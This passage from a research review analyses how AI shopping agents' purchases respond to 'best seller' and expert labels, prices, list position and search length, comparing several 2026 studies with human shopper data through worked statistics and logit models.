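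A gap of 53 points means shares of about 77% and 23%, so the sentence multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 3.3. If one product is clearly better and would win 95% of the time without the sentence (odds of 19), adding the sentence raises its share to 98.4%. Adding it to the worse product instead raises that product's share from 5% to 14.7%. The marked product's average share is then (98.4 + 14.7)/2, or 56.6%, a gap of only 13 points. The same factor of 3.3 can therefore produce both of GPT-5's results.

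Cherep and colleagues instead think that agents follow a hierarchy, in which they compare ratings first, then prices if the ratings are equal, and use the sentence only if the prices are equal too. In one of their follow-up tests, a clearly lower price made a product more likely to be chosen, but further reductions added little. This supports a hierarchy, because under a logit a bigger discount should have kept helping until the agent chose the product nearly every time. But Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had sentence effects of 30 points or more on the original pairs, where the sentence should have had little effect under a strict hierarchy, so neither account fits every model.

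On either account, near-ties matter more under a vague instruction, because the agent has little besides ratings and price to go on. Once it has narrowed the options to a few cheap, well-rated pairs, ratings and price no longer separate them, and a sentence or the order of the tabs can decide the purchase. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents what the user cared about, that priority mostly determined their choices.

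Researchers who report a label's effect on an agent therefore need to say how similar the products were. The sentences still had a significant effect on 12 models with the original pairs, which are probably closer to what a shopper would find on a typical page.

### From two products to a full page

Choosing between two tabs resembles the last step of a shopping trip, when the agent has opened the pages of two shortlisted products. Position biases differed between the grid and the ranked list in ACES, and with tabs they can even reverse. In Allouah and colleagues' ranked list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, but in ABxLab both favoured the second tab. GPT-4o slightly favoured the first option when Buecheler and colleagues put two product cards in one prompt, but it chose the first-viewed product only about 30% of the time when the tabs were fully matched.

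Cherep and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 20 sets of three products and six models. Being first in the list lowered a product's chances by 16 to 37 points, and the effect was significant for five of the models. They regard this as confirming the main result, but it isn't clear whether "first in the list" refers to tab order or viewing order. If it means tab order, the test counts against the idea that agents simply favour the left-hand tab.

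The influence of labels may carry over somewhat better, although this isn't visible in the raw figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more strongly to "Overall Pick" in ACES than Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 did, yet it has the smallest sentence effect of the three on ABxLab's fully matched pairs, at 35 points against 56 and 57. It also has by far the largest order effect, which leaves fewer choices for the sentence to change. Dividing each sentence effect by 1 − L, as in the two-product example, and ignoring the sign of L gives 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 73 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 66 for GPT-4.1, so most of the difference disappears. The comparison with ACES is rough, because ACES showed a badge in a screenshot and ABxLab averages over ten sentences.

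### Thirty people and the same pairs

Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 people online to make 50 choices each from the original pairs. Participants chose the product with the sentence 9.9 points more often. The effects of order (4 points), higher rating (5 points) and lower price (9.4 points) were not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible to these biases than people are "across all measured dimensions".

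The table doesn't support this for the sentences. On the original pairs, the sentences affected 9 of the 17 models less than they affected the people. The effects of up to 60 points come from the matched pairs, which the people never saw. People, too, might rely more on a "best seller" claim when nothing else separates two products.

The human averages also combine 30 different shoppers, while each model is more like one shopper making 1,500 choices. If half of the participants always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average price effect would be zero even though price decided every choice. Ratings or prices may therefore influence individual people even when the average effect is small, because their opposing preferences cancel out.

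The order effects are the hardest to compare. People chose in a simple custom interface, while the agents switched between browser tabs and relied on written notes. Even if all 1,500 human choices were independent, the margin of error on the 4-point human effect would be about ±5 points. Cherep and colleagues also cite research in which people choosing between two items showed a preference of around 30% for the first, so human order effects aren't always small.

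A better comparison would give agents a task that people have already done. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* does this by reusing the procedure and materials of a published experiment on human shoppers. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) adapts the same task for models that output a choice directly instead of writing text. The agent buys six groceries, choosing between two products for each. Each grocery has its own tab showing both products, so a preference for the last tab viewed can't favour either one.

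## Measuring a label's pull in money while controlling its slot

Cherep and colleagues measured the effect of "best seller" sentences as a shift in selection share. That shift depends on how evenly matched the two products already were, and no share can go above 100%. In an audit from October 2026, Buecheler and colleagues measured labels in money instead. They added a sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. This percentage increase is the sentence's price-equivalent. For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% and the strongest best-seller claim was worth 21.4%.

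### Two cards and eight prices

In each trial, the agent reads a prompt about a customer who wants to buy, for example, over-ear headphones. It also reads two product cards called "Left" and "Right", each with a name, price, star rating, number of ratings and short description. The agent then answers, in one word, which of the two it would recommend.

Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs of headphones ($60 to $200) and six pairs of coffee machines ($50 to $300). The two products in a pair had the same rating, specifications and starting price, but one had a label, a sentence added to the end of its description. The labelled product cost 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% more than its rival. They ran 24 counterbalanced trials for each pair at each of these eight prices, so testing one sentence on six pairs took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials. The whole audit had 113,472 trials.

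The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Micro, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The main trials ran in July 2026. The study excluded an eighth model, Nova Pro, because 21% of its answers were unusable.

Let g be the extra price of the labelled product and S(g) its selection share at that price, averaged over the pairs, both slots and both choices of which product carries the sentence. Then

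price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The audit tests only eight values of g, so the researchers draw a straight line between neighbouring points and find where the share crosses one half. If the share is still above one half at 26%, they report only a lower bound. If it is below one half at equal prices, the price-equivalent is zero or less.

Earlier measures of a label's value in money were less direct. *Incumbent Advantage* tested sentences and discounts in separate experiments. An expert-style claim let an unknown brand beat a famous one 73.3% of the time, and the paper valued the claim at about 15.3%, the discount that would have won equally often. This method can't value a sentence that wins more often than the largest discount tested, which won only 81.5% of the time. The newer audit sets the sentence against the price in the same trial.

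### What a share near 100% hides

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. When the added sentence instead said that each unit had a serial number printed on the housing, it chose the headphones with that sentence in 99% of trials. The selection shares are almost the same, but GPT-4o would accept a 12.9% higher price with the best-seller sentence, about $17 on a $130 pair, and only a 2.0% higher price with the serial-number sentence.

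A logit shows why the shares fail to separate them. Suppose a sentence adds δ to the log-odds of choosing a product, and each extra 1% on the price takes away λ:

S(g) = 1/[1 + exp(−(δ − λg))]

The share is one half when δ = λg, so the price-equivalent is δ/λ. With λ = 0.5, a sentence with δ = 5 is worth a 10% price difference and one with δ = 10 is worth 20%. At equal prices, the agent would choose the labeled product in 99.3% of trials with the first sentence and 99.995% with the second. In 144 trials, it would choose the other product about once with the first sentence and probably never with the second, so the researcher would hardly see a difference.

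The table gives GPT-4o's results for the main sentences.

| Sentence on the labelled product | Share at equal price (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
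| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

The two measures can rank sentences in opposite orders. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the scarcity claim more often than the one with the claim that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, but it gave up the scarce product at a far smaller premium. This was possible because the weight on price, λ, changed with the sentence. If λ were fixed, the share and the price-equivalent would both rise with δ and so rank the sentences in the same order. In the logit that Buecheler and colleagues fitted, each extra 1% in price multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 0.33 when neither card had a sentence, by 0.74 with the strong best-seller claim and by 0.90 with the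 "keep it" claim. Some of this weaker response to price may come from averaging pairs whose choice shares cross one half at different prices.

The "keep it" comparison also differs slightly from the others because the rival's card said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it, so the 22.3% is what GPT-4o would pay for one wording of a fact over the other.

### Meaning, length and relevance

The value of the popularity claim jumps when "over 1,000 customers" becomes "over 10,000", but the stronger claim also adds "best-selling", so the number of customers may not explain the jump.

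A longer description could make a product look better. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with hotel rooms. Llama 3.3 70B valued access to the hotel club at about HK$1,874 a night when the prompt included a description of what the club offered, and at HK$864 when it didn't. To test for length, Buecheler and colleagues gave the rival headphones a neutral sentence as long as the strong best-seller claim. The claim was still worth 10.6%, so most of its effect came from its wording rather than its length.

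The effect also depends on how relevant the sentence is to the product. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9%, while a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6%. As with the "Overall Pick" badge in ACES, a large effect doesn't show that the agent is wrong to follow the sentence.

Other studies support the low value of scarcity. *Incumbent Advantage* put its scarcity sentence at 1.3%, and *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Sabbah and Acar (2026), reports inconsistent or negative effects of scarcity cues across four models. These results are consistent with the weak or negative effect of "Only X Remaining" in ACES.

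Buecheler and colleagues also tested how labels combine, which ACES couldn't do. They put milder popularity, expert and scarcity sentences on the same product and found no detectable difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects. But the test was imprecise. For the expert and scarcity sentences together, the estimated difference was 4.4 percentage points of price, with an interval from −5.9 to 14.6.

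### Large values from models that ignore price

The price-equivalent, δ/λ, can be large because the sentence strongly affects the model's choices or because price barely affects them. A sentence with δ = 2 gives a share of 88% at equal prices whatever λ is, but its price-equivalent is 1.8% when λ = 1.1 and 20% when λ = 0.1.

To separate the sentence's effect from that of position, Buecheler and colleagues also offered each model two identical products at different prices, without any sentence. The second column of the table shows how often the model chose the product that cost 10% more. The last column shows how much more the first product had to cost before the model stopped favouring it. The other columns give price-equivalents for headphones.

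| Model | Chose the dearer product at +10% | Best-selling, 10,000 | #1 best-selling, 100,000 | Audio experts | Scarcity | First slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
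| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | at least 80% |

Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products nearly half the time, so price had little effect on its choices. This mostly explains its very large label values, such as a best-seller claim estimated to be worth more than the full price of the headphones. Its small values are also unreliable, since the 95% interval for the expert recommendation runs from 1.7% to 26%.

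GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to compare because both almost always rejected the more expensive of two identical products. The expert recommendation was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which probably reflects a real difference in how strongly it influences their choices. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scarce product only 19% of the time, so scarcity made it less likely to choose a product.

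A single number can mislead even when comparing these two models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strong best-seller claim was worth 1.8% when all six pairs were pooled, but the median of the six separate values was 10.0%. The pooled figure was lower because in some pairs the model stopped choosing the labelled product at low premiums, which pulled the average share below one half even though other pairs stayed well above it.

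### How strong the first slot is

GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time overall and about 65% of the time with sentences worth less than 3%. These rates understate how much it relies on position when nothing else separates the products. When the two products were identical and had the same price, every model chose the first one nearly every time. In most of GPT-4o's other trials, a price gap or a strong sentence determined its choice.

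A very small price difference, perhaps only a few cents, overcame GPT-4o's preference for the first slot. The estimate is a 1.0% premium, but the lowest premium tested was 2%, and a sudden drop in the preference anywhere between 0 and 2% would give roughly the same estimate. For GPT-4o mini, the first slot was worth a 14.0% premium, as much as the strongest best-seller claim.

Llama-3.1-8B has no identifiable price-equivalents because it took the first product in about 97% of trials. Reusens and colleagues excluded the same model from their hotel study, along with other small models that consistently chose the first room.

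The first card was always the "Left" option, so a habit of answering "Left" would look the same as a habit of choosing the first product. Swapping the two option names in half of the trials would distinguish the two habits.

### One label with three prices

The price-equivalent of a sentence depends on the labelled product's slot. The table gives GPT-4o's values for headphones in each of the two slots, their mean, and the value pooled from all trials.

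| Sentence | Labelled product first | Labelled product second | Mean of the two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 1.6% | 0 or less | – | 0.7% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 7.1% | 0 or less | – | 1.3% |
| Best-selling, 10,000 | 16.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| #1 best-selling, 100,000 | 22.8% | 20.4% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| Audio experts | 25.7% | 13.1% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Scarcity | 6.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
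| Printed serial number | 7.2% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |

For scarcity, the pooled value is less than half the mean of the values for the two slots. The shares behind this can be roughly reconstructed from the published figures. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the scarce product in about 100% of trials when it was first and 90% when it was second, an average of 95%. At a 2% premium, the shares were about 76% and 1%, an average of 39%. If the average falls in a straight line between these two points, it reaches 50% at a premium of 1.6%.

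At 3.5%, the mean of the two slot values, GPT-4o would almost never choose the scarce product when it comes second. The product's average share could then reach one half only if GPT-4o always chose it when it comes first, and GPT-4o already did so less than always at 2%. Even at 1.6%, GPT-4o isn't indifferent in either order. By the same reconstruction, it chooses the scarce product about 81% of the time when it comes first and 19% when it comes second.

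This is why Buecheler and colleagues call the pooled value a summary over balanced orders and not a position-free preference. The 1.6% applies to a shop that lists the scarce product first in half of cases. If the shop listed it first in three quarters of cases, with the same agent and the same sentence, the product's share at a 2% premium would be about 57% instead of 39%, and the price-equivalent would be above 2%.

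*DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of answers, aims to recover the preference a judge would have if position had no effect. It uses a logit model in which each judge has a constant bonus for the first slot, then estimates and removes that bonus. In this model, the preference without the bonus differs from a product's share of choices averaged over both orders, unless both are one half. In that case, the bonus raises the product's share in first place by as much as it lowers it in second.

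This favours the price-equivalent, because it uses the premium at which the average share is one half. If the slot added a constant bonus, position would not affect the pooled value for a single pair, even though balancing shrinks the shares at other prices towards 50%. The same holds if the agent ignores the products in a fixed fraction of trials.

Neither assumption is safe here. The pooled value averages six pairs, and the bonus may differ between them. The benefit of first place also varied a lot with the sentence. Moving the labelled product from second to first added 2.4 percentage points to the price-equivalent of the strongest best-seller claim, but 12.6 to that of the expert recommendation. If the effects of slot, sentence and percentage premium were additive, both gains would be the same. A seller therefore can't calculate a label's worth in a given slot by adding a standard amount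 for that slot.

### A model that returns probabilities

The slot mattered more for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Buecheler and colleagues gave it the same cards in late September 2026. With the strongest best-seller claim, Jev still preferred the labelled headphones at a 26% premium when they came first, but no longer preferred them at 4.2% when they came second. Pooling the two positions gives 15.4%, which describes neither case well.

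Jev chose the first product in 60.1% of trials, but it doesn't favor the first option in every task. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used Jev to repeat political science studies, found a slight preference for the second-listed statement in one study and almost no preference in another. A position correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

The value of the strong best-seller claim on headphones also depended on the input format, rising from 2.0% to 10.8% when Jev received the product cards as structured data instead of the usual prompt.

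### When a picture makes the slot decide everything

Buecheler and colleagues also tried to measure how much money a better product photo is worth. They rendered the two cards as one screenshot, with one product on a plain white background and the other in a more attractive scene. At equal prices, the vision model chose the first product in every trial. Each photo therefore won exactly half the time, and they couldn't estimate the better photo's value.

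The model took the first product less often as the price gap grew, so it was reading the cards. But when one product cost 30% more than the other, the model still chose the first one in 78% of trials. The more expensive product came first in half of those trials, so the model must have chosen it in at least 56% of that half to reach 78% overall.

Photos may still have an effect despite the failure. When the model saw the images one at a time, it rated the improved one as slightly more premium. Testing one product at a time, perhaps by asking the model what price it would accept, could measure the photo's value because the model would have no first slot to choose.

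### Six pairs and mostly one wording

A label's value varies a lot across the six product pairs in each category. For GPT-4o, the strong best-seller claim was worth 10.0% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. The 95% interval around the pooled 12.9% is 10.9% to 17.1%, which may still be too narrow for headphones in general. Both categories are consumer electronics, so the values might differ for groceries or hotel rooms.

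The main comparison tested most types of cue in only one wording. The low value for scarcity comes from "Only a few left in stock", and a more specific or urgent sentence might do better. When the researchers rewrote one complete product description in twelve truthful ways, keeping the same facts and claims, its price-equivalent varied from 2.3% to 8.0%. The price-equivalent of the strongest best-seller claim also varied, from 16.4% to 24.7%, when they changed the wording of the question.

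Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the broad ranking more than the exact percentages, and treat 3% as the smallest value the method can usefully measure. By that standard, GPT-4o's 0.7% for "A popular choice" and 1.6% for scarcity are close to zero, while 12.9% and 21.4% are clearly larger.

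## Longer shopping sessions: which listings agents open and which they buy

In the price experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, the agent always received both product cards before it chose. On most shopping sites, an agent first gets a list of results, then opens some listings and buys one. Rank can therefore affect both which listings the agent opens and which of those it buys.

### How top ranks can win without a position habit

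Suppose a shop lists eight equally good pairs of headphones. An agent opens only the first two listings in half of its sessions and all eight in the other half. It then buys one of the opened pairs at random, so position does not affect its choice among them. The table shows each listing's share of purchases.

| Sessions counted | Listing 1 or 2 | Any of listings 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened two | 50% | 0% |
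| Agent opened all eight | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All sessions | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| Only sessions in which the agent opened that listing | 31.25% | 12.5% |

The agent buys each of the top two listings five times as often as any other listing. A researcher who recorded only the purchases would conclude that the agent had a strong habit of choosing by position.

Recording which listings the agent opened helps, but it can still mislead, as the last row shows. Among opened listings, the top two seem to have an advantage because the agent sometimes opens them with only one rival. The advantage disappears when the researcher compares listings the agent opened in the same session, as in the first two rows.

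Stopping early can also hide a product preference. Suppose one pair is better than the rest and the agent buys it whenever it opens its listing. On shuffled pages, that pair is in the top two a quarter of the time, where it always sells. Otherwise it sells only in the long sessions, so its share is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%. That share makes the agent's preference look fairly modest.

*Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019), a theoretical paper on consumer search, derives rank effects of this kind for shoppers who discover products one after another and may stop before they reach the lower ones. These effects are the same size however long the list is, whereas longer lists generally reduce rank effects for shoppers who know the whole list and choose which products to inspect. An agent that scrolls through screenshots resembles the first kind of shopper, and one that receives the full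 page as text resembles the second. Researchers could test which model fits an agent by lengthening the list and checking whether rank effects shrink.

### What randomly ordered hotels showed about people

The best human benchmark is an Expedia experiment that showed some people the site's usual hotel ranking and others the hotels in random order. About 30% of the searches in the public data set had a random order, according to *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026). Raluca Ursu analysed the experiment in *The Power of Rankings* (*Marketing Science*, 2018). An earlier version, Ursu's 2016 dissertation, covers 166,036 searches over eight months, with about 27 hotels per search. Those searches were left after Ursu removed more than half of the original data, partly because of errors such as rooms priced at over $19 million a night.

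In the random order, a higher rank made people more likely to click on a hotel but did not affect whether they booked it after clicking. Under Expedia's own ranking, rank appeared to affect both steps. Ursu attributes this difference to Expedia putting the most relevant hotels near the top, so a person who clicks on a high-ranked hotel is more likely to find one that suits them.

*The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92. Earlier estimates for hotels, made without randomized rankings, went as high as $35.

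People who click near the top of a randomly ordered list may want to save effort, or they may assume that the site lists better hotels first, since nobody has told them that the order is random. Expedia often inserted discount ads for unnamed hotels at certain positions in the list, and Ursu used these ads to separate the two explanations. People were less likely to click on a hotel when one of the ads had pushed it down. Ursu concludes that rank affects clicks by changing how much effort searching takes. The evidence is good but not decisive, because some people may judge a hotel by its place on the page even if an ad moved it there.

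### Agents that open more of the list

Wadi and Ma looked for the same two effects in agents. Their paper *Does Rank Still Matter?*, posted in August 2026 and revised in October, compares 7,000 sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than the people did, and rank had less effect on which listings the agents opened.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* found a similar difference. When the songs in its experiment were in random order, most of the language models showed low position bias, and people showed more. Choosing songs is quite different from shopping, but this result makes it less likely that the difference comes from one particular shop design.

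Agents may search widely simply because opening another page costs them little. Wadi and Ma tested something close to this in a separate working paper on a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, which Market Business News describes in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. With a vague goal, they chose the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions when requests were free, and in 29% when each request had a simulated cost of $10. They often skipped the package weight, without which they couldn't compare unit prices. An agent whose operator limits its steps or spending might therefore search much less than the agents in *Does Rank Still Matter?*

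### The neglected middle

The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Wadi and Ma did not find this pattern in people, and they connect it to the "lost in the middle" effect, which *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) describes as language models' tendency to use the ends of a long context more than the middle. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* traces position bias partly to the models' design. Attention layers relate words to one another, and adding more of them amplifies the influence of earlier parts of the input. Training data can add to the bias.

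Because of this dip, a weaker average effect of rank doesn't mean every listing is better off with agents. The following inspection rates are invented.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Agent | 90% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 70% |

The agent opens 3.1 listings on average and the person opens 2.5. In a linear fit, the rate falls by 20 points per rank for the person and 5 for the agent. This is consistent with what Wadi and Ma found about inspection, but the second and third listings still do worse with the agent.

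A test with two products can't show a penalty for middle positions, and a short list may not be long enough to show one. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested models on lists of five hotels. Averaged over the models, the second hotel was recommended 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the last hotel 3.7 points less often, with no rise in recommendations towards the end of the list. Most models were nearly neutral about position, but gemini-2.0-flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. These figures measure only final recommendations, so agents could still be less likely to open listings in the middle.

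### More reasoning, but not always more searching

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. Higher effort also reduced the middle penalty in every model that had one.

Part of the effect at low reasoning effort could come from shorter searches. If an agent opens fewer listings when it reasons less, top-ranked products will face fewer rivals, as in the eight-headphone example. The agent will then seem to favour them in its final choice even if it gives no weight to position. Comparing only the listings opened in the same session would show whether it still favours higher-ranked products.

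*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra effort helps agents buy the best product. It used nine simulated marketplaces and ran each task with and without steering, meaning features such as sponsored slots, biased rankings and late fees that favour certain products. Each request had exactly one best answer. With about 70 products per task and all the steering switched on, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time at low effort, 50.0% at medium and 48.3% at high.

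At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs without steering on a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. With steering, it stopped on page 1 in all 50 runs and never bought the best product. More reasoning seems to have helped the model compare the products it had found, but not to have made it search further.

Telling the model to search broadly and verify its choice raised its success rate only to 13.3%. When Li and colleagues instead gave it a tool for checking whether its search was complete enough, the rate rose to 66.7%. Each version had only 15 runs, but the large gap suggests that the main problem was deciding when to stop searching.

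### When a better slot keeps rivals closed

Li and colleagues also moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. Agents had opened it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

The 15 extra visits can't explain the increase in purchases, because they would have led to roughly no more purchases if agents had treated the product the same way after opening it. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence changes how agents treat a product after they see it, which looks like the opposite of Ursu's result for people.

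But this could happen even if the agent has no position habit at the final choice. An agent that finds an acceptable product early may buy it without opening the better ones further down. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation, attributing the failure to "premature search closure". The product's new slot would then have raised its sales because agents left its rivals unopened. To test this, researchers could look only at runs in which the agent opened both the promoted product and the best one.

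The slot was also sponsored, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of position from that of the label. In a second test, which separates the two better, Li and colleagues switched on only the biased search ranking. GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort then bought the best product 75% of the time, compared with 100% without steering. These requests were specific enough to give the agent clear grounds for rejecting the inferior products, so rank might matter even more under a vague instruction.

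### Do displayed attributes matter more than placement?

Wadi and Ma suggest that they may, once people leave the searching to agents. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, a trade-press test from late November 2026, gives some support for this with newer models. Nine models, including Claude Opus, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, chose presents from lists of ten products in rotated order. On the lists without a fake deal, the product rated 4.9 stars accounted for 78% of purchases. If the models had picked at random or always taken the same slot, it would have accounted for about 10%.

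Placement still made a large difference in the same test. The models bought an obviously fake deal, with a perfect rating and a very low price, 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed elsewhere. First place can therefore nearly double a product's sales even when attributes matter more overall.

The suggestion is most convincing for listings that the agent reaches, because a good price on page 40 can't influence an agent that stops on page 1. When the list is short or the agent reads every result, a seller may gain more from a better rating than from a better position. But in a catalogue of thousands of products, position may determine whether the agent compares the ratings at all.

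Single-screen tests leave out this first stage. Allouah and colleagues found large position effects that differed by model, but their agents saw all eight products in one screenshot. The headphone agent from the start of this section strongly favours the top two listings in a longer session, but it would show no position effect in a single-screen test if it compared everything on the screen. A default measured on one screenshot is therefore evidence about the final comparison, and researchers need data on which listings the agent opens before they can apply it to a whole shopping trip.

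Measuring a default at a single reasoning setting causes a different problem. In the earlier two-product example, a position habit lowered product A's balanced share from 70% to 62%. If higher effort removed the habit and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 70%, and a researcher comparing only these two figures might conclude that reasoning had strengthened the agent's preference for A. A's shares in each slot would reveal the mistake, because they would differ at low effort and match at high effort.

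## Lists sorted by popularity, where rank carries information

Live shops usually order their lists by relevance or sales. When an agent is told only to "buy headphones" and several pairs look alike, it may reasonably treat a high rank or a best-seller label as evidence that a product is good. If so, much of the preference for certain positions measured in experiments with shuffled lists could be a sensible inference that fails because the order there is random.

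Rank can carry information, as this objection assumes. Expedia, for example, normally ranks more desirable hotels higher, according to *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022). On labels, Buecheler and colleagues note that a sentence's influence on a choice doesn't by itself show an irrational bias.

### When taking the top item is sensible

Suppose two products look alike to the agent. On a site with honest sorting, the higher-ranked one is better in 70% of cases, so an agent that takes it does better than one that picks at random, which gets the better product 50% of the time. On a site that shuffles its list, the higher-ranked product is better in 50% of cases, so following rank works as well as picking at random.

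If the agent doesn't know which kind of site it is on and gives honest sorting a probability of q, then

P(top product is better) = 0.7q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.2q

This is above one half whenever q is above zero. Taking the top product would be a mistake only if the site tended to put worse products first, for instance because it sold the top slots.

Once an agent has evidence of its own, following rank can make it choose worse products. Suppose the agent can also compare specifications, and this comparison identifies the better product 60% of the time, independently of rank. On the honest site, rank gives the top product odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the specifications favour the lower product, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which leaves 1.56. The top product is still better with a probability of 61%, so the agent should follow rank over its own comparison. On the shuffled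 site, an agent that did the same would get the better product 50% of the time, instead of the 60% it would get by following the specifications.

The agent could hardly tell from a single page that an experimenter had shuffled it. A list of eight products contains four separate pairs of neighbours. Suppose honest sorting puts the better product higher in 70% of such pairs, and the agent starts out thinking that honest sorting and shuffling are equally likely. Suppose also that it judges every pair perfectly and finds the higher product better in two pairs and worse in two. That exact pattern has a probability of 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.044 under honest sorting and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under shuffling, so the agent's belief in honest sorting falls only from 50% to 41%. Experiments with shuffled pages can therefore measure how strongly an agent follows rank, but they can't show that following it is a mistake.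 The same is true of the "Overall Pick" badge in ACES.

### Do people treat rank as evidence?

*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), a study of the local-services site Thumbtack, suggests that visitors may trust an intelligently ordered list, and that their position bias may change once they recognise a poor one. The researchers swapped one pair of neighbouring professionals in each treated search rather than shuffling the whole list, mainly because a full shuffle would have harmed the marketplace. This method would also suit tests of shopping agents, because it leaves the rest of the list as trustworthy as before.

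*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) provides some evidence that people can follow rank without treating it as a sign of quality. The odds that a participant clicked on an accurate result fell by about 16% with each step down the page, but participants' ratings of how trustworthy the results were didn't vary with rank. If they had used rank as evidence of reliability, the ratings should have fallen too. Trustworthiness isn't the same as product quality, but researchers could run a similar check on agents by asking them to rate every product as well as choose one.

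### 48 songs and 168,480 agents

When a shop sorts its list by popularity, an agent that chooses by popularity and one that chooses by list position make the same choices. This problem arises in one condition of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, an October 2026 paper by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues.

The researchers generated 48 songs with Suno, a music generator, so that no model's training data was likely to include the songs or anything about their reputation. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing any audio, and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

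The 13 models ranged from Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had 12,960 agents, divided among three conditions:

| Condition | Recommendation counts | Order of titles | Agents per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hidden | Random for each agent | 1,440 |
| Weak influence | Visible | Random for each agent | 8 groups of 720 |
| Strong influence | Visible | Most recommended first | 8 groups of 720 |

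The strong-influence prompt also stated how the list was sorted.

The human comparison came from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs with or without download counts. Those participants listened to the songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and saw them in a grid that wasn't sorted by popularity, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative.

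They measured how far each group's recommendations departed from the independent ones. If p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in a group and p₀(i) its share in the independent condition, then

divergence = Σ p(i) × ln[p(i)/p₀(i)]

which is zero when the two sets of shares match. Every model diverged significantly under weak influence, where position had nothing to do with popularity, so the counts alone moved choices. The models' mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

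The models' mean divergence was 65% higher under strong influence than under weak influence, and it rose in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under strong influence, the most popular song was also at the top of the list, so the increase could come from its popularity or its position.

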